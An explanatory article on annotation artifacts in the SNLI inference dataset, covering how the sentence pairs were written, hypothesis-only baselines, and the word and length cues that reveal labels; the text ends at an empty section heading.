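# Annotation artifacts in the SNLI dataset, and the stress tests that expose them

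## What is natural language inference, and how was the SNLI dataset made?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), released in 2015, contains about 570,000 English sentence pairs labelled this way, and for some years it was the standard dataset for training and testing NLI models. In 2018 several groups of researchers found that the people who wrote the sentences had left patterns in their wording that predict the label, so a model could score well without drawing the inference. Researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts. They come from the way SNLI was made, and how much they matter depends on what people took a high score to mean.

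### The task and its labels

In each pair of sentences, the first is the premise, which the reader takes as true, and the second is the hypothesis, which the reader judges against the premise. *Natural Language Inference over Interaction Space* (Gong, Luo and Zhang, 2017) defines a hypothesis as entailed if it must be true when the premise is true, contradicted if it must be false, and neutral otherwise.

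Entailment in NLI is looser than entailment in formal logic. NLI grew out of a series of public challenges in recognizing textual entailment (RTE), which began in 2005. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) recounts that the organisers counted a text as entailing a hypothesis if a typical person would infer the hypothesis from the text. In the first challenges, systems had to decide only whether the entailment held. The fourth and fifth made contradiction a separate label, creating the three-way classification that SNLI later adopted.

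*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives this SNLI premise as an example: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis is "There are at least three people on a loading dock", since one woman and two men make three. The neutral hypothesis is "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", which may well be true, but the premise doesn't say why she is selling them. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", but it contradicts the premise only if the reader assumes that selling involves taking money and that both sentences are about the same woman. A typical person makes both assumptions without noticing, although strict logic doesn't require them.

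### How the pairs were collected

Before SNLI, the datasets for this task were small. The RTE sets surveyed in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) had fewer than a thousand examples each, and the largest comparable set with human labels had 4,500 training examples. Neural networks need far more because they have very many parameters to fit. To get more examples, Bowman and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write new sentences following set instructions. About 2,500 workers took part.

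Almost all of SNLI's premises are captions that other crowd workers had written for an earlier project, Flickr30k, which collected roughly 160,000 descriptions of some 30,000 photographs. About 4,000 pairs from a pilot study use captions from another image collection, and these pairs appear only in the training data. The captions worked well as premises because they describe scenes literally, whereas a photographer's own caption might only name the trip on which the photo was taken.

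Workers saw a photo's caption but not the photo. The instructions, which included a worked example, asked them to use the caption and their general knowledge of the world to write three alternative captions: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Bowman and colleagues set no minimum length and accepted bare noun phrases, but they warned workers against reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few had done. The average hypothesis has 8.3 words and punctuation marks, compared with 14.1 for the average premise.

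Annotators usually receive a finished text and choose a label for it, but the SNLI workers were given the label first and wrote a sentence to fit it. This method is inexpensive and guarantees nearly equal numbers of the three labels. However, any habits a worker has when writing, say, a false caption will carry over into the sentences labeled "contradiction".

Bowman and colleagues then checked about 57,000 of the pairs, roughly a tenth of the total. Four other workers labeled each pair, which made five votes including the author's own label. After finding random guessing in an early batch, the researchers restricted this job to about 30 trusted workers. A label with at least three votes became the "gold" label, the one treated as correct. No label got three votes for 2% of the checked pairs. All five votes agreed for 58% of them, and the gold label matched the author's for 91%.

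The dataset has 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development (comparing versions of a model while building it) and 10,000 for the final test. No Flickr30k caption occurs in more than one of these parts. Researchers usually drop the pairs without a gold label. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) reports that this leaves 549,367 pairs for training, 9,842 for development and 9,824 for the final test.

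Validators checked all 20,000 development and test pairs. The rest of the 57,000 checked pairs, about 37,000, came from the training set, so more than nine in ten training pairs carry only the label their author was writing for. Judging by the agreement figures, most of these labels are probably right. But the validators labeled each pair as a whole, and nobody asked them whether the hypothesis alone was enough to identify the label.

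### Why both sentences describe one event

Bowman and colleagues illustrate a difficulty in the task with two sentences, one saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they could describe different boats. Annotators who make different assumptions about this will disagree about the label, however carefully they read.

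Both general rules cause problems. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, almost no sentences contradict each other, apart from broad universal statements. Always assuming a shared event would mean that "Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined the US Supreme Court" contradicts "Somebody had a sandwich for lunch", because a single event cannot be both.

Bowman and colleagues chose the second rule. They asked workers for another caption for the same photo, which kept the sentences close enough to the premise for the rule to seem natural. Given a caption about a dog lying in the grass, a worker could assume that the photo had one prominent dog and write a false caption about that dog. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't remove the difficulty entirely, but few captions would lead a worker to write about something as unrelated as the Supreme Court.

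Unlike SNLI, the older RTE datasets did not assume that both sentences describe the same event. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) illustrates the difference with one sentence about a president visiting Alabama and another about a president visiting Mississippi. The pair is neutral under the older practice but a contradiction in SNLI. Under the SNLI convention, replacing a word with one that excludes it is therefore enough to create a contradiction. This makes contradictions easy to write and later made them easy to generate by program for test sets.

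The convention also limits how well a model trained on SNLI works on other data. Bowman and colleagues tested one of their SNLI-trained networks on SICK, an older entailment dataset, without further training. It got 46.7% of the pairs right, and it labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. They tentatively attributed this to differences in how the two projects presented the task. A model that has learned to treat any mismatch as a conflict within one scene would make this error, but their experiment did not isolate the cause.

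### The models in the early studies

The models in the early studies all start from pretrained word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, usually 300 in these studies, that represents one word. The studies use GloVe vectors, which are computed from statistics on which words occur near each other in a very large body of web text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. "Dog" ends up near "puppy", which helps with entailment, but "red" also ends up near "blue", so closeness alone does not distinguish a synonym from a mutually exclusive alternative. Some models adjust the vectors while training on SNLI, and others leave them fixed.

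The simplest design is a bag-of-words model, which uses the words of a sentence but not their order. Bowman and colleagues built one that adds up the word vectors of the premise, does the same for the hypothesis, and passes the two sums to a small neural network that predicts a label. "A dog bit a man" and "a man bit a dog" give the same sum.

A sentence encoder is meant to do better by turning the whole sentence, including its word order, into one vector. The best-known example is InferSent, introduced in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017). It uses a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes the sentence word by word in both directions while updating a running memory. The LSTM produces a vector for each word, and InferSent combines these into one vector by keeping the largest value in each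 position. The same encoder processes the premise and hypothesis separately, producing vectors u and v. A classifier then receives u, v, their absolute difference |u − v| and their element-by-element product u ∗ v, so the model compares the two sentences only after encoding each one.

The third type aligns words across the pair before classifying it. The decomposable attention model (DAM) of Parikh and colleagues scores every premise word aᵢ against every hypothesis word bⱼ as eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ) · F(bⱼ), where F is a small network and the dot multiplies two vectors into one number. The model converts the scores for each premise word into weights that sum to one and uses them to form a weighted average of the hypothesis words, βᵢ, which represents the part of the hypothesis that aᵢ lines up with. A second network compares aᵢ with βᵢ. The model does the same for each hypothesis word, adds up the comparisons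 on each side and classifies the result. Parikh and colleagues motivate the design with a long sentence about Bob, who cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning. To see that Bob is awake, a reader only has to match "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake". The basic version of DAM ignores word order, so it too is a bag-of-words model.

*Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2016) introduced ESIM, a model that restores information about word order. A bidirectional LSTM first processes each sentence, so the vectors the model aligns carry some of each word's context. After the alignment, a second bidirectional LSTM runs over the word-by-word comparisons and combines them.

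### What the scores were taken to show

Researchers compare these models by accuracy, the percentage of test pairs for which a model gives the gold label. Accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with, usually the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most frequent label. Glockner and colleagues count 3,364 entailments, 3,236 contradictions and 3,215 neutral pairs in the SNLI test data, so a program that always answers "entailment" gets 34.3%.

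| Model | Word order | SNLI test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | not used | 34.3% |
| Sum of word vectors (Bowman and colleagues) | not used | 75.3% |
| InferSent | used | 84.5% |
| DAM, basic version | not used | 86.3% |
| ESIM | used | 88.0% |

Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the same test at 87.7%. By that yardstick ESIM had drawn level with people.

In 2017 it was natural to read such numbers as progress in understanding language. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) made the strongest argument for this reading in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They wrote that success at NLI requires a model to "fully capture sentence meaning", including what words mean and how they combine, and that a model without that ability is bound to fail on at least some typical examples. Conneau and colleagues described SNLI as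 "explicitly constructed in order to require understanding sentence semantics". They also had some evidence, since sentence vectors from their SNLI-trained encoder did better than earlier, unsupervised ones on a range of other language tasks. Gong and colleagues credited their model, another aligner, with "high-level understanding" of the sentence pair.

Williams and colleagues thought SNLI was too easy because it was built from short captions of visible scenes, where tense and belief hardly matter. They built MultiNLI (MNLI), a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs collected in much the same way from ten genres of written and spoken English. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so the test also measures how well a model handles unfamiliar kinds of text.

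A high score is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. Even if nobody could master NLI in general without understanding sentences, a model might still get 88% of some ten thousand caption pairs right by other means, and accuracy does not show which means it used. The table already gives some reason for doubt, since DAM beats InferSent without using word order, even though a sentence's meaning depends on it. When Chen and colleagues replaced the LSTM in ESIM's first stage with a network that handles each word by itself, accuracy fell by less than two points. Parikh and colleagues concluded that, for this task at least, comparing pairs of words matters more than representing whole sentences.

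Bowman and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2015. One of their baselines, a simple classifier that weighs individual words and word pairs, matched their LSTM. After only 100 training examples, its most heavily weighted features included "playing" in the premise paired with "outside" in the hypothesis, as a sign of entailment. Most of the photographs show outdoor scenes, so this rule usually gives the right answer, but people also play indoors. A simple decision rule like this, which works on most of the training data but is not valid inference, is called a heuristic.

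## How well can a classifier label SNLI pairs without reading the premise?

In 2018 three papers showed that a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses labels about two thirds of the test pairs correctly, roughly twice the majority baseline.

### Why withhold the premise?

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so someone who sees only the hypothesis should have no basis for choosing one. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) gives the example "Two children are swimming in the pool". A premise about two boys swimming in the pool entails this hypothesis, and one about two women swimming there contradicts it. Tsuchiya counts a premise about two girls playing basketball as neutral, though SNLI's workers, who assume that both sentences describe the same event, might call that a contradiction too.

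A hypothesis-only classifier learns to predict SNLI labels from the hypotheses, without the premises, and is tested on hypotheses it hasn't seen. If its accuracy is above the majority baseline of 34.3%, the hypotheses must contain information about their labels.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) treat dependence on both sentences as necessary for interesting inference, but they do not say what would be sufficient. They took the idea from work on the Story Cloze task, in which a system is given a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. A year earlier, Schwartz and colleagues had achieved the best results on that task with a simple classifier that ignored the story and used only the writing style of the endings.

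### The results on SNLI and MultiNLI

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and pairs of adjacent words. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses correctly. They got similar results from logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each word or short string of characters, and from a version of DAM that could not see the premise. On MultiNLI, fastText scored 53.9% on genres that appear in the training data and 52.3% on genres that don't, while always guessing the most common label would score about 35%.

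Poliak and colleagues used a stronger model, InferSent. It normally compares a vector for the premise with a vector for the hypothesis, but they gave the classifier only the hypothesis vector. Accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI. On MultiNLI, it was 55.5% for genres seen in training and 55.2% for unseen genres. They used the MultiNLI development sets because the test labels were not public.

Tsuchiya used the simplest classifier, naive Bayes. It picks the label y with the highest value of P(y) × P(x₁|y) × P(x₂|y) × …, where the xᵢ are the words of the hypothesis. P(y) is how common the label is in the training data, and P(xᵢ|y) reflects how often the word occurs in hypotheses with that label. The formula ignores word order and treats each word as independent of the others, yet the classifier reached 63.3% accuracy on SNLI. It correctly identified 68% of the entailments, 61% of the neutral pairs and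 61% of the contradictions.

Stronger classifiers have since done only slightly better. BERT and RoBERTa are larger networks that learn from a great deal of ordinary text before they are trained on NLI. Given only the hypotheses, BERT labeled 70.1% of SNLI pairs correctly in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), and RoBERTa labeled 70% correctly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022). These scores show that a model could ignore the premise and still do well, but not that models trained on both sentences do ignore it.

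Accuracy records only whether the classifier's first choice was right. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measured instead how much the input reduces a model's uncertainty about the label, in bits. They trained one copy of BERT on the input and another on an empty string, so that the second could learn only how common each label is. The information that BERT can use is then

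I(X→Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the copy without input gives to the correct label, and H(Y|X) is the same average for the copy with input. Three equally common labels carry log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so that is the most any input could supply. On SNLI the full pair supplied between 1.06 and 1.31 bits, depending on the label, and the hypothesis alone between 0.55 and 0.59. The premise alone supplied almost nothing, as one would expect when workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. By this measure, BERT gets nearly half of its usable information about the label without the premise.

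### Ten datasets and three origins

Poliak and colleagues tested whether the way people build a dataset explains the result by running the same classifier on ten datasets, which they sorted into three groups.

Workers wrote the hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI. In five other datasets, including the older SICK dataset from the previous section, the hypotheses came from rules, programs or existing text, and workers only judged the pairs. Of the other four, ADD-1 inserts or removes an adjective before a noun, and SciTail turns school science questions and answers into statements. MPE uses four captions of one photograph as the premise, and in JOCI workers rate how likely an automatically generated hypothesis is.

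The remaining three datasets are automatic conversions of data for other language tasks. DPR tests what a pronoun refers to. SPR has statements about the participants in an event, such as whether the judge was aware of a dismissal. FN+ replaces a word of the premise with a possible paraphrase.

| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Approximate size | Hypothesis-only | Majority baseline | Gain in points |
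|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | written by workers | 550,000 | 69.00% | 34.28% | 34.72 |
| MultiNLI (familiar genres, development set) | written by workers | 425,000 | 55.52% | 35.45% | 20.07 |
| SciTail | judged by workers | 25,000 | 66.56% | 60.04% | 6.52 |
| JOCI | judged by workers | 30,000 | 62.61% | 57.26% | 5.35 |
| ADD-1 | judged by workers | 5,000 | 85.27% | 85.27% | 0 |
| SICK | judged by workers | 10,000 | 56.87% | 56.87% | 0 |
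| MPE | judged by workers | 10,000 | 42.40% | 42.40% | 0 |
| SPR | converted automatically | 150,000 | 86.57% | 65.44% | 21.13 |
| FN+ | converted automatically | 150,000 | 61.11% | 57.48% | 3.63 |
| DPR | converted automatically | 3,400 | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0 |

The two worker-written datasets have the largest relative gains. The classifier doubles the majority baseline on SNLI and beats it by 57% on MultiNLI, compared with 32% on SPR. But Poliak and colleagues found "no obvious unifying trends" by origin, and every group in the table contains datasets on which the classifier beats the baseline. Asking people to write a sentence for a given label therefore does not seem to fully explain the gains.

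The ranking also depends on how the gain is measured. A classifier can't double a baseline of 65%, so relative gains can be larger on datasets with a low baseline. As a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, the gain is largest on SPR, at 61%, compared with 53% on SNLI and 31% on MultiNLI. On SPR, the hypothesis-only classifier even beat 80.6%, the best published result for a model that read both sentences.

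The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer. A neural network trained on only a few thousand examples may always predict the most frequent label even if the hypotheses contain clues, so the lack of gain is only weak evidence that these datasets are free of them.

The evidence for SICK is a little better, because Tsuchiya's much simpler classifier failed on it as well, answering "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs. SICK and SNLI both use captions from Flickr30k and have similar vocabularies, but SICK's sentences were derived with handwritten rules. Tsuchiya suggests that this difference may be why only SNLI has the problem. That is plausible, but SNLI has more than a hundred times as many training pairs, which could also explain the difference in results. SICK also has easy cues. Gururangan and colleagues cite Lai and Hockenmaier's earlier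 finding that negation and word overlap were highly predictive of its labels.

### A clue to the label, or knowledge of the world?

One cause of a high hypothesis-only score is a clue in the wording of the hypotheses, as in the FN+ dataset. Its makers created many of the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in a word that is not a paraphrase. This sometimes produced nonsense, as when "That is the way the system works" became "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that their classifier had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the non-entailed ones. The classifier had probably learned to spot bad grammar, which has nothing to do with inference.

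In SPR the classifier seems to use knowledge about the world. It correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", but it failed when the subject was an expression like "Some" or "Each side", which means little without the premise. Poliak and colleagues don't regard using such knowledge as wrong, since people also use it to understand language, but it doesn't test inference from the premise. They cite a probabilistic definition by Glickman and colleagues, under which a premise entails a hypothesis only if it makes the hypothesis more likely to be true. Under that definition, no premise entails that Paris is the capital of France if the reader is already certain of it.

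For SNLI, clues in the wording of the hypotheses explain a classifier's success better than general knowledge does. Each hypothesis describes a particular photograph, and general knowledge can't settle whether an unknown photograph shows a man asleep. It may help a little, since a hypothesis that would be absurd for almost any photograph is probably a contradiction. But most of the signal must come from what workers chose to write for each label, and the words they favoured confirm this. The problem lies in the selection of pairs as a whole and, as Gururangan and colleagues stress, doesn't make any individual pair incorrect.

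The distinction between reliance on known facts and the hypothesis-only effect matters more for large language models, because they acquire a great deal of knowledge in pretraining. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) attributes that reliance to pretraining and the hypothesis-only effect to artifacts in the supervised training data.

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of prior knowledge by testing models without first training them on an inference dataset. They asked LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, then compared the answers with the models' judgements on full pairs. Some pairs had an irrelevant premise, such as "George Bush resided in Texas" for the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas. The models were about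 twice as likely to wrongly report an entailment if they already took the hypothesis to be true. Prior knowledge is the more likely cause, because the models had not been trained on thousands of examples from which they could learn a dataset's labelling habits.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, found that language models could answer many BioASQ questions without the evidence because they had already learned the answers, not because the questions contained clues. BioASQ pairs yes/no questions about biomedicine with passages of evidence, which correspond to SNLI's hypotheses and premises. A classifier trained only on the questions got 64.5% right on recent test sets, just below the majority baseline of 64.9%. When the researchers removed the evidence, language models still kept between 64% and 89% of their above-chance performance.

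### How to run the check on a new dataset

Feng and colleagues set out the procedure in four steps:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep, in this case the hypothesis.
2. Strip everything else out of the training and test examples.
3. Train a fresh model on what remains of the training examples.
4. Measure its accuracy on the stripped test examples.

The training step is essential, because a clue may be peculiar to one dataset, and a model that is only prompted has no chance to learn how that dataset's hypotheses vary with the label. Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) prompted two Gemma language models with only the hypotheses from *SEA-NLI*, a dataset about Southeast Asian culture. The models got F1 scores of 21% to 29% (F1 penalises both missed and false uses of each label). The researchers took these scores, which are below the 33.3% expected from random guessing, as a sign that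 the dataset is robust. However, a sensible reader without a premise would answer "neutral" every time, which gives an F1 of only about 17% when the three labels are equally common. In the same study, a rule that ranked hypotheses by length alone scored 39% on the part of the dataset with balanced labels, so the hypotheses did contain some clue to the label.

A hypothesis-only score should be compared with the majority baseline on the same test set. RoBERTa falls from 91% to 70% on SNLI without the premise, but 70% is still twice the baseline. A large drop from the full-pair score therefore doesn't establish that a dataset has no hypothesis-only artifacts. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) draws that conclusion about its own dataset because RoBERTa and a similar model for scientific text do much worse on hypotheses alone than on full pairs.

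On a small test set, a difference between the classifier and the baseline could be luck. Tsuchiya used a sign test, which takes the pairs that only one of the two gets right and calculates the probability that coin tosses would divide them at least as unevenly. That probability was about 6 × 10⁻²⁰² for SNLI and 0.65 for SICK.

A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs takes little compute and makes it easy to see which words matter. Its score is only a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, because a stronger model might find clues that it misses. Ethayarajh and colleagues show formally that if a stronger family of models V includes every function available to a weaker family U, then H_V(Y|X) can't exceed H_U(Y|X), since V can always use U's best rule. Even a stronger classifier can miss clues that a person would notice. Hypotheses in DPR repeat the whole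 premise with the pronoun filled in, so a person could often reject a wrong one, such as "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves", without seeing the original, but the InferSent encoder did no better than chance.

It therefore makes sense to run a strong classifier as well as a simple one. Poliak and colleagues recommend testing every new NLI model against a version of itself that sees only hypotheses. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis still used a simple classifier, logistic regression on the words and word pairs of MultiNLI's hypotheses. It got 54.3%, almost the same as fastText's score in 2018. They note that a fine-tuned encoder would probably find more clues, and they recommend publishing a hypothesis-only analysis alongside results on NLI datasets.

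A dataset can contain artifacts even if a strong hypothesis-only classifier does no better than chance, because some clues need both sentences. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Only the combination revealed the label, so a model that saw both could score 100% without any inference, but the code words didn't help a hypothesis-only classifier.

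Giving BERT only the last noun of the premise along with the hypothesis raised its accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%, correcting 15% of the hypothesis-only version's errors. For example, BERT predicted entailment from the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" alone, but correctly predicted contradiction with the word "camera" added. The closest training examples were captions in which children smile at a camera.

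## Which features of the sentences give the label away, and where do they come from?

Some of SNLI's clues are in the hypothesis alone, such as the word "nobody" or the length of the sentence. Others appear only when the two sentences are compared, such as "white" in one and "black" in the other. Most of these clues probably come from a few habits that workers developed while writing false, true or merely possible captions. No single clue gives away the label of many pairs, so a model needs a great many clues to score well.

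### Measuring how much a word reveals

The simplest measure is the share of a word's occurrences that fall under one label. Poliak and colleagues compute it as

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

The word "sleeping" appears 108 times, apparently in the 10,000-pair development set, and 95 of those occurrences (88%) are in contradictions. If the word were unrelated to the label, the share would be close to a third.

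Gururangan and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

PMI is zero for an unrelated word and positive for a word that favours the label. Dividing p(word, label) by p(word) gives p(label | word), so with three equally common labels PMI is log(3 × p(label | word)). *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) points out that ranking words by PMI on a balanced dataset is the same as ranking them by p(label | word).

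Both measures are unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets a perfect score of 1, even though one occurrence is very little evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore use add-100 smoothing, which adds 100 to the count of each word under each label before they calculate PMI.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) reports counts of adjacent word pairs in SNLI's training data. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always in a contradiction. Without smoothing, its contradiction share is 1 and its PMI is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Smoothing changes the counts to 1,884 contradictions out of 2,084 occurrences, which lowers the share to 0.90 and the PMI to 1.44 bits. The share for the word that occurs once drops to 101 out of 301, barely above a third. The table repeats the calculation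 for two more of the paper's word pairs.

| Phrase | Occurrences | Share in contradictions | PMI (bits) | PMI with add-100 smoothing | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nobody is" | 1,784 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.44 | 60 |
| "is sleeping" | 3,737 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 1.30 | 68 |
| "in the" | 33,127 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 33 |
| a word seen once | 1 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.01 | 1.4 |

The last column uses a test that Gardner and colleagues propose instead of smoothing. It asks how surprising the observed share p̂ would be if the word had nothing to do with the label:

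z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √( (1/3 × 2/3) / n ),

where n is the number of occurrences. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI at once and tightened the threshold to allow for that, so a word needs a z of about 5 to count as a clue.

By this standard, SNLI has far more clues than a PMI ranking shows. The words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to". For entailment, "there" ranks first and "near" fifth. A PMI list would leave such words out because each is only weakly associated with its label. But they are so common that chance can't explain the association, and a model encounters them in a large share of the pairs.

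### The telling words

These are the five words with the highest smoothed PMI for each SNLI label, reported by Gururangan and colleagues. Each percentage is the share of that label's training hypotheses that contain the word.

| Label | Words, from the highest PMI down |
|---|---|
| Entailment | "outdoors" (2.8%), "least" (0.2%), "instrument" (0.5%), "outside" (8.0%), "animal" (0.7%) |
| Neutral | "tall" (0.7%), "first" (0.6%), "competition" (0.7%), "sad" (0.5%), "favorite" (0.4%) |
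| Contradiction | "nobody" (0.1%), "sleeping" (3.2%), "no" (1.2%), "tv" (0.4%), "cat" (1.3%) |

The 0.1% figure for "nobody" is almost certainly too low. SNLI has about 183,000 contradictions for training, so 0.1% would be about 180 hypotheses. Román Jaimes counts 1,784 cases of "nobody is" and 340 of "nobody has", all contradictions, and these two phrases alone make up 1.2%. The smoothing also suggests that the figure is too low. With only 180 occurrences, "nobody" would have a smoothed share of 280 out of 480, or 58%, and "sleeping", at about 86%, would rank far above it.

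Different words give the label away in MultiNLI, because most of its premises don't describe photographs. "Some", "something" and "various" point to entailment, and "because" and "popular" point to neutral. Negation matters more than in SNLI, with "no" occurring in 7.6% of MultiNLI's contradictions and "never" in 5.0%.

Short phrases can predict the label even better than single words. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, allowing gaps between them. Hypotheses containing "in this picture" are labeled entailment 96.4% of the time, and those containing "dog", any one word, then "sleeping" are labeled contradiction 97.5% of the time. Those with "tall human" are labeled neutral 99.7% of the time. The phrase is an odd way to describe a person in a photograph, and it occurs in at least 500 hypotheses, so it may well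 be the habit of a few prolific workers.

### Sentence length

Neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. Gururangan and colleagues report that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words and punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more are neutral, and a similar share of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. For very long or very short hypotheses, a program can therefore predict the label from length alone about half the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. The effect is weaker in MultiNLI, possibly because the genres differ in style.

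The difference fits the three jobs workers had to do. They could easily write a caption that was certain to be true by leaving details out, but a caption that only might be true needed some detail that the premise didn't mention.

### The habits behind the clues

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted routines to write their captions quickly. For the true caption, workers often made the premise vaguer. They replaced a dog with an animal, a guitar with an instrument, a beach with "outdoors", and an exact number with "some" or "at least" a certain number. Román Jaimes gives the pair "A dog runs in a field" and "An animal is outside", where the worker generalised both the dog and the field.

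For the caption that might be true, workers added a plausible detail that the photo couldn't confirm or rule out, such as a person's height, mood or reason for doing something. This explains "tall" and "sad", and probably also "for" and "to", which often introduce a purpose. In one of Román Jaimes's examples, a man doing tricks on a dirt bike becomes a man practising for BMX. Liu and colleagues find that "vacation" is neutral in 91.0% of cases and "winning" in 89.9%. Both words describe circumstances that a short caption seldom mentions.

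The easiest way to write the false caption was to deny the premise outright. Given a boy in a large pool, a worker could write that nobody is in a pool. Workers could also say that the person was asleep. Most captions describe somebody doing something, and as Poliak and colleagues observe, being asleep contradicts almost any activity. Three of the ten contradiction words they list are "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps", and four others ("nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty") deny that anyone or anything else is there. "Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photos show dogs. The task didn't reward less obvious contradictions, so workers had little reason to look for them.

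Workers also relied on stereotypes to invent details. In *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017) used pointwise mutual information to find which hypothesis words were associated with which premise words. Premises about women were associated with "hairdresser" and "gossip", while "engineers" was among the words associated with men in neutral pairs. Gender stereotypes seemed strongest in neutral pairs, perhaps because workers guess from stereotypes when they are asked to write something that might be true.

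### Did the example in the instructions plant some of the clues?

Every worker saw the same worked example. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", Bowman and colleagues suggested these three sentences:

- "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false

In the example shown to workers, the true caption contains "animals" and "outdoors" and omits the number of dogs. The possible one adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues think that the example primed workers to do the same, and its wording closely matches the words that give the label away. The false caption, which uses "sitting on", may have influenced workers too. In Román Jaimes's counts, that phrase occurs 5,774 times, 58% of them in contradictions.

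Such a match doesn't prove that the example caused the habit. Someone who had never seen the example might still replace "dog" with "animal", since that is an obvious way to write a sentence that has to be true. A person who is sitting can't be running, so "sitting" would be useful for writing contradictions in any set of action photos. Collecting the same data with and without the example would give proper evidence.

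In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) report a similar comparison for two other datasets, both made up of questions written by crowd workers. The most common question pattern became much rarer when the instructions contained no examples. They also studied the instructions of 14 datasets, not including SNLI. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions followed one pattern, such as starting a question with "How long", and so did about 60% of the questions workers then wrote.

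These results make priming in SNLI likely, but the example can't be the whole explanation. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" are among the strongest clues to contradiction, and none of them appears in the example. A different example would probably have changed some of the words that give the label away, without stopping annotators from writing whatever sentence was easiest.

Collecting more sentences in the same way doesn't help either, and Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple model. Suppose there are only two labels and that, in an unbiased pool of examples, a certain word occurs equally often with each. Someone draws examples from the pool and keeps all of those where the word has label A. If the word has label B, they reject the example with probability r. For every two examples with the word, one of each label, they keep on average 1 with label A and 1 − r with label B, so

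p(A | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is a half if workers reject none of the B examples, two thirds if they reject half of them, and 1 if they reject all of them. The formula doesn't include the number of examples, so a larger dataset has the same bias but gives stronger statistical evidence of it. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as an approximation of what biased writing does to the data, and don't claim that workers think this way.

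### Clues that need both sentences

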